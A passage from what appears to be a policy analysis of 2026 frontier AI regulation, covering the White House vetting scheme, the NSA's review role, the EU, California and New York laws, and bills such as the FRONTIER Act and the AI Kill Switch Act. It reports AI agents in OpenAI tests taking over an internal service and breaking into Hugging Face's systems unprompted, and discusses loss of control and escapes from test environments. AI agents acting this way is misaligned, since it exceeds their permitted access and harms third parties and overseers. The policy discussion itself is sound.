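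*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models would be exempt. These seem to be the models that most need checking before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. But a US scheme that covered open models would still not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a voluntary scheme could not have forced Moonshot to submit the model. Including American open models would have closed part of the gap, though it would have somewhat burdened the companies that compete with the Chinese ones.

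Nolan reports that some makers of open models were unhappy to be exempt because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Semafor found concern that companies not invited to the briefing would stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the White House had not done so, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

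Conner also asks whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because the public relies heavily on tests by AISI. AISI's December results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra show that at least some sharing has continued.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models, although no law establishes a licensing system. The government sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets early access and influences when a company may release it. Companies can formally refuse, but the treatment of Anthropic showed them what might happen if they do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime"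 and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration did.

When the controls on Anthropic ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. His wording gave the critics some support, because granting approval is what a licensing body does.

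The charge fits the events of June and July well, but it is based on two models, and the government never ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The clearest test would come if a company refused a review and released a dangerous model anyway. The scheme is voluntary if the government then does nothing, but Conner is right if it imposes an export control the next week.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses its reasons and courts can review them. He worries about a president who can use this power in secret. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders cannot tell whether it suspended Fable 5 because of the model's cyber abilities or to punish the company.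 The government could also choose political allies as trusted partners. Anthropic similarly said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The administration says it favors a voluntary scheme because heavy rules would slow American companies and cooperation gets secure technology into use faster. Trump added in September that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, that companies understand they have to police themselves, and that law enforcement would catch people who misuse AI.

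Speed is a better argument for the scheme. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a review process, while Congress may need years to pass a law. Agencies can also adjust the classified threshold as models improve. Keeping the test secret makes sense too, because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. But neither point explains why the administration also keeps secret the procedure, the meaning of "state-of-the-art" and how it chooses partners, since a company could know all of these without learning any of the test questions.

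It is also hard to attribute the companies' cooperation to the scheme being voluntary. In May, before the suspension, Axios reported that the leading developers already saw working with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the suspension. The threat of such steps may be the main reason the companies cooperated, in which case a scheme without that threat would get less cooperation.

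### Who checks the NSA?

Under the order, the NSA helps design the classified test, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, the government will delay models that add nothing to what attackers already have.

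The order requires the NSA's director to consult other officials, including the head of CISA, but they are all part of the same administration. The NSA also has its own interest in early access to a model that finds thousands of unpatched flaws, whatever the test result, because it can use such flaws to spy on foreign networks.

The Federation suggests bringing in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST, the US standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, because hospitals and banks currently cannot find out how to qualify. Both changes look like a small burden compared with suspending a model by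 mistake. The outside check would add some time to the review, although the centres could do much of the work while the NSA runs its own tests.

AISI provides a partial check because it publishes results for many of the same models. If the NSA decided that a model that had beaten Zero Energy was not a covered frontier model, outsiders would have good reason to question the decision, but only if they knew about it.

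### The September accord and its deadlines

After break-ins by AI agents over the summer, the administration again chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord. Each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an outside auditor check them and set up a board committee to read the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

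Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. If that report is right, it counts against relying on companies to police themselves, since the staff who saw the problem could not get the company to fix it.

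On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for their commitments, which the original accord lacked. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

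The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord therefore targets accidents like the Hugging Face breach more than crime, and rules on developers are most likely to work against accidents. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every December deadline before anyone outside it has tested a sandbox.

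### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union and two American states have passed laws that bind developers. The table gives their main duties for the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Main duty | Test the model, then assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
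| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can the regulator restrict a model? | Yes | No | No |

The EU's law is the strongest of these. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Riegler and colleagues note that the European Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary,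 restrict its availability.

Unlike the American framework, the EU's duties do not exempt open-weight models that pose systemic risk. The Commission could tell a company like Moonshot to stop offering such a model in Europe. This would keep the model out of European companies' products, but a criminal could still download it elsewhere. The duties would therefore do more to make developers test their models before release than to stop their use afterwards.

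California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them if they break their own plans. To count as catastrophic, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law's cyber clause covers an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused enough damage, but criminals ran it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. Most of the AI-related cyber harm seen so far therefore falls outside the clause.

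New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach fairly closely because the governor negotiated changes to align them. Its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours would be useful in a fast-moving case. That is still too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but a report could warn other companies before they make the same mistake.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Neither company needed a regulator to ask. These laws may have made it riskier to keep quiet, but outsiders can't tell whether they had that effect.

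The one visible use of SB 53 has been in a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and cites SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53 itself. If the argument succeeds, the act could matter more through private lawsuits than through its fines, because it would help hold developers liable when an AI agent hacks someone without being told to.

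Any effect of regulation on the number of attacks will be very hard to detect. The FBI's and Verizon's latest figures stop in 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules. The figures for 2026 will cover a year in which models improved faster than ever, defenders patched thousands of flaws, and the US government suspended two models and delayed a third. To isolate a rule's effect, researchers would need to follow particular groups of attackers or defenders before and after it, so a government would have to arrange the study before it acts.

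## Proposed rules and the objections to them

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace the administration's voluntary scheme with binding law, but Congress has passed none of them. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as waiting in committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

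Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act on the same day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is only an outline so far. Two Democrats and a Republican published it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

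| Proposal | Status | Main duties on developers | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, then sent to House committees | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, admit outside assessors | The commerce secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Be able to shut a model down | The Department of Homeland Security |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only, November 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | The government, in emergencies |
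| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | Admit outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### Testing before release

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, asked Congress to make AI companies test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities before release. Johnson reports that Plummer also wanted companies to report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had argued that the government, not the companies, should set the safety standards.

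The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, contains a strict version of this rule. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, the bill would bar developers from releasing the largest models without going through a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would also have officials use the test results to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements, according to the bill text reproduced on Congress.wiki.

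The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker version. A federal centre would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and the developer could launch if the centre missed its deadline. The rule would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time. In a hypothetical case where five companies each release a model every two months, the centre would face 30 evaluations a year. If it could finish only 20 on time, developers could launch the other 10 models before testing was complete.

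The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to test their models under their own published safety plans and release the results by launch day. It would not require anyone outside the company to approve a model before launch. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier all-clear no longer held. But the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, so the first assessments might start a year and a half or more after the bill passed.

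The proposals differ most on who may do the checking. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous. But it would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

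Either arrangement would be better than the current one, in which outside testers need an invitation. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), METR investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation, and non-disclosure agreements limit what its researchers can discuss.

However, no tester can certify a model as safe because, as Riegler and colleagues point out, a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do with a better harness. They accept that this is a good argument for restricting access as a precaution when a developer cannot tell how dangerous its model will be in other hands.

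Testing is most valuable for American open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Testing does not cover foreign developers who release their models elsewhere. A test at launch also comes too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. Senators Cantwell and Rounds therefore want federal standards for the environments where developers build and test models, including protection against escapes.

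### Reporting incidents

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Loss of control over a model would count as such an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

This rule might have made a difference in July. On 5 July, OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal software service. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if this counted as one, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's live systems. An official who read the report promptly could have asked OpenAI to justify resuming the test.

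The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. Cantwell and Rounds cited revelations that hundreds of incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, may have gone unnoticed at OpenAI for months. A duty to keep and search test records would close much of this gap. The bill also lets only officials with a specific need to know see the reports, so a warning might not reach other developers in time.

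The bill has a bigger gap for crime, because its definition of an incident leaves out ordinary misuse unless the misuse causes a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the 2025 espionage campaign, because it kept control of its model and the known damage was far too small to count as a catastrophe. Adding serious misuse to the definition would put little extra burden on developers, since the leading ones already investigate it.

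### Power to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day if they could not shut down a covered model. In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

OpenAI chose to resume testing, so the lack of an off switch was not the main problem there. A shutdown order could have prevented the breach only if the government had known about the danger, so the power to order a shutdown depends on incident reporting.

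The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis, and Congress would get a copy within three days.

This would improve on the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the government gave Anthropic no details of its concern. On the public evidence, a jailbreak that found minor, known flaws would not have met the bill's standard. The Institute for Law & AI argues that even if the suspension was justified, officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

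The bill protects companies less well against short suspensions. A developer could demand a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run it and could take 30 days to decide. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A suspension of less than three weeks, like the one in June, could begin and end without any judge considering it. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a reason other than imminent catastrophe, such as foreign access.

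Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to block a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

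Independent review by a judge is valuable, but a developer could publish a model's weights while the court was still hearing the case. An order that took effect immediately and lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within about ten days would avoid that delay and keep the independent review.

No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, which would nominally include distilled models. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unaffiliated person with a copy of the weights, or a Chinese company with no American assets, could probably ignore it.

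### The billion-dollar threshold

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft apply only to catastrophes, which they define, much as California's SB 53 does, as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In Anthropic's draft, the danger must come from bioweapons, loss of control or a cyberattack, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of *Politico*'s report.

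A thousand break-ins that cost $5 million each would add up to $5 billion in losses, but each would be far too small to count under the FRONTIER Act. NotPetya would have qualified. The ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover is less clear, because the Act counts only damage to or loss of property, and a court would have to decide whether that includes five weeks of lost production.

A high threshold makes sense for a power to switch off a product that millions of people use, but less sense for safety plans. The FRONTIER Act's plans also cover only catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply fully and still ignore the cyber harm its model was most likely to cause.

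The bill handles marginal risk better. It disregards information from a model if people can find something similar in a public source other than an AI model, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's would have given the same answer. The clause on cyber weapons is less clear because it covers only help that "is not publicly available", without specifying whether help from a free open-weight model counts as public.

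### Liability

Senate negotiators want AI firms to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Victims can usually sue a company that breaches this duty. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as the backstop for developers' other obligations, as long as the law contains no blanket exemption.

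Suppose that sealing a test environment properly costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The seal prevents $8 million of expected harm, so a developer that always had to pay for the damage would buy it. If victims noticed only half of the break-ins, the seal would save the developer just $4 million in expected payments, and leaving the environment unsealed would be cheaper. Liability therefore works much better alongside a duty to report incidents.

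Liability is suited to accidents because the developer is known. It also covers companies that sell harnesses, if their products cause harm. It does little about anonymous crime, and a court judgment against a foreign developer may be impossible to enforce.

### Security duties on software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the software that attackers target. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and require makers of software and connected devices to fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates for as long as they support a product. Riegler and colleagues highlight its rule that manufacturers must use due diligence in checking any outside code they build into a product, including free open-source code, and cannot pass all the responsibility back to the code's author.

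This rule could help with the backlog of open-source flaws that AI has found. Companies that build products on volunteers' code often pay nothing towards patching it. If those companies were responsible for the security of the finished product, they would have good reason to pay for fixes.

Security duties help against every attacker, whichever model the attacker uses. But they do little for owners who never install updates, or for old products that have lost support, such as the outdated PHP versions that ran at roughly 15% of PHP addresses. They are also slow to take effect. The EU adopted the act in 2024 and gave manufacturers about three years to prepare.

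The FRONTIER Act contains nothing comparable. This is a serious omission if, as the patching figures suggest, most attackers get in through known but unpatched vulnerabilities.

### The light-touch case

Some think tanks would rather pay for defence than regulate developers. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation in April 2026, Kertai and Castro argued in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* that the federal government had concentrated on securing AI systems and done too little about attackers using AI against other targets. They proposed joint testing with developers, shared intelligence on new attack methods and a one-time $500 million matching credit to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

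The credit looks cheap next to the yearly cost of cyberattacks to the United States, which Kertai and Castro put in the tens of billions of dollars. If that cost is $50 billion, the credit would pay for itself by preventing 1% of one year's losses. If private funders matched all of it, preventing 2% would cover the combined spending. If confirming and patching each flaw cost $5,000 (an invented figure), clearing the 4,458 open-source flaws in Anthropic's backlog would cost about $22 million.

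The main problem is the matching requirement, because a large bank can pay its half but a rural hospital that cannot afford a security team probably can't. Grants would suit such organisations better. Kertai and Castro also wrote before agents broke into Hugging Face, and a partnership does not stop a developer from running an unsafe test.

At the December hearing, Republicans and industry groups argued that regulators should make more use of existing laws. Representative Burlison mentioned the laws against computer crime, fraud and theft, though the computer crime laws probably do not cover accidents. Chilson wanted the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive business practices.

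A deception case requires a misleading claim, so a company that says little about safety is unlikely to face one. If the law required developers to publish safety plans, as the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline propose, the commission could bring cases against those that misled the public about following them. Even someone who prefers existing law therefore has reason to support this modest new rule. Democrats on the committee promised to go further in the new Congress, with investigations and new rules for AI companies.

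### Criminals can switch models

Critics object that criminals will move to open-weight and foreign models. How much this matters depends on the rule. A shutdown order gives criminals a strong reason to switch, while a duty to report incidents gives them none because it takes nothing away from them.

How much harm a rule prevents also depends on the threat. Suppose that each year, misuse of closed models adds $400 million to criminal losses and accidents during developers' tests cause $100 million in damage. A rule blocks half of each, but 80% of the blocked criminals switch to an equally useful open model. The rule then prevents $40 million of crime and $50 million of accidents, even though crime does four times as much damage. These figures are invented, and the known harm from accidents is much smaller than $100 million a year.

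Rules could also push honest customers towards foreign models. If American open-weight developers had to wait for their models to be tested and Chinese developers did not, some businesses would choose the Chinese models, and the US government would have less influence over the tools American companies used. Short deadlines for testers would reduce this problem.

More efficient training could also put capable models outside the rules. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The under secretary could raise the Act's threshold but not lower it. A model below the threshold may eventually be as good at hacking as today's best models, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

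### Who gains from the rules

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules serve the industry they are supposed to control.

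The worry is reasonable, because complying would take a larger share of a smaller company's spending. If the FRONTIER Act cost each large developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company that spent $1 billion on AI over three years would pay 3% of that amount to comply over the same period, while a company that spent $10 billion would pay 0.3%.

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, replies that the bill spares smaller developers because its requirements depend on AI spending. The bill's text supports this. A company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would only have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report incidents. Only the biggest companies would need a licensed assessor. Amodei's waiting period would also burden whichever company was ahead the most, which counts against the objection that it would protect market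 leaders.

Anthropic's draft bill is more vulnerable to the charge, but for a different reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce them on everyone. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators under the draft. But Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and containment failures, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

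The clearest benefit to the companies would be relief from state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, admit auditors or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Developers would get a single set of rules, but states could no longer respond if the federal rules proved too weak. The SAFE AI outline would let states adopt stronger protections, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked. Letting states exceed a federal minimum seems safer while nobody knows which rules work, although complying with several sets of rules would cost developers more.

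### Rules on models miss the harness

Riegler and colleagues object that rules on models overlook the harness, which accounted for nearly all of the results in their own experiment. They would require whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to assess its offensive abilities.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already treats a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it as a manufacturer. But the EU's AI rules mostly don't cover harness builders. Under guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a harness uses no training compute.

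The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because its duties fall on companies that train frontier models. A contractor that only builds tests for those companies, as Irregular did for Anthropic, would have no duties of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, accepts that the model may one day be the wrong thing to regulate. The foundation sees it as an advantage that, under the bill, Congress would not write today's technical standards into law.

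Riegler and colleagues concede that criminals would ignore a duty on harness builders. Their proposal is aimed at evaluators, companies that build products on AI models, and buyers who test those products, so that governments can base decisions on accurate measurements. They still consider restrictions on models necessary against attackers who will not comply. The objection is therefore a good reason to test models in the best harness available and to assess commercial harnesses too, but it does not justify leaving models unrestricted.

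### How the instruments compare

The entries in this table are judgements, and they assume that officials enforce each rule competently.

| Instrument | Criminal use of closed models | Open-weight models | Foreign models | Harness builders | Accidents in developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Helps, by showing which safeguards a model needs | Helps only before American developers release the weights | Little effect | Little effect unless the rule covers harnesses | Helps only if testing starts before the launch stage |
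| Incident reporting | Helps only if the rule covers misuse | Little effect, since developers cannot see how people use them | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect if developers search their records |
| Power to stop a model | Strong effect, until criminals switch | No effect on existing copies | Little effect | Cuts off closed models only | Strong effect if the government knows in time |
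| Liability | Weak, since victims rarely know which model criminals used | Weak | Weak | Helps where a known company caused the harm | Strong effect if victims learn of the break-in |
| Security duties on software makers | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Protects possible victims |
| Funding for defence | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Protects possible victims |
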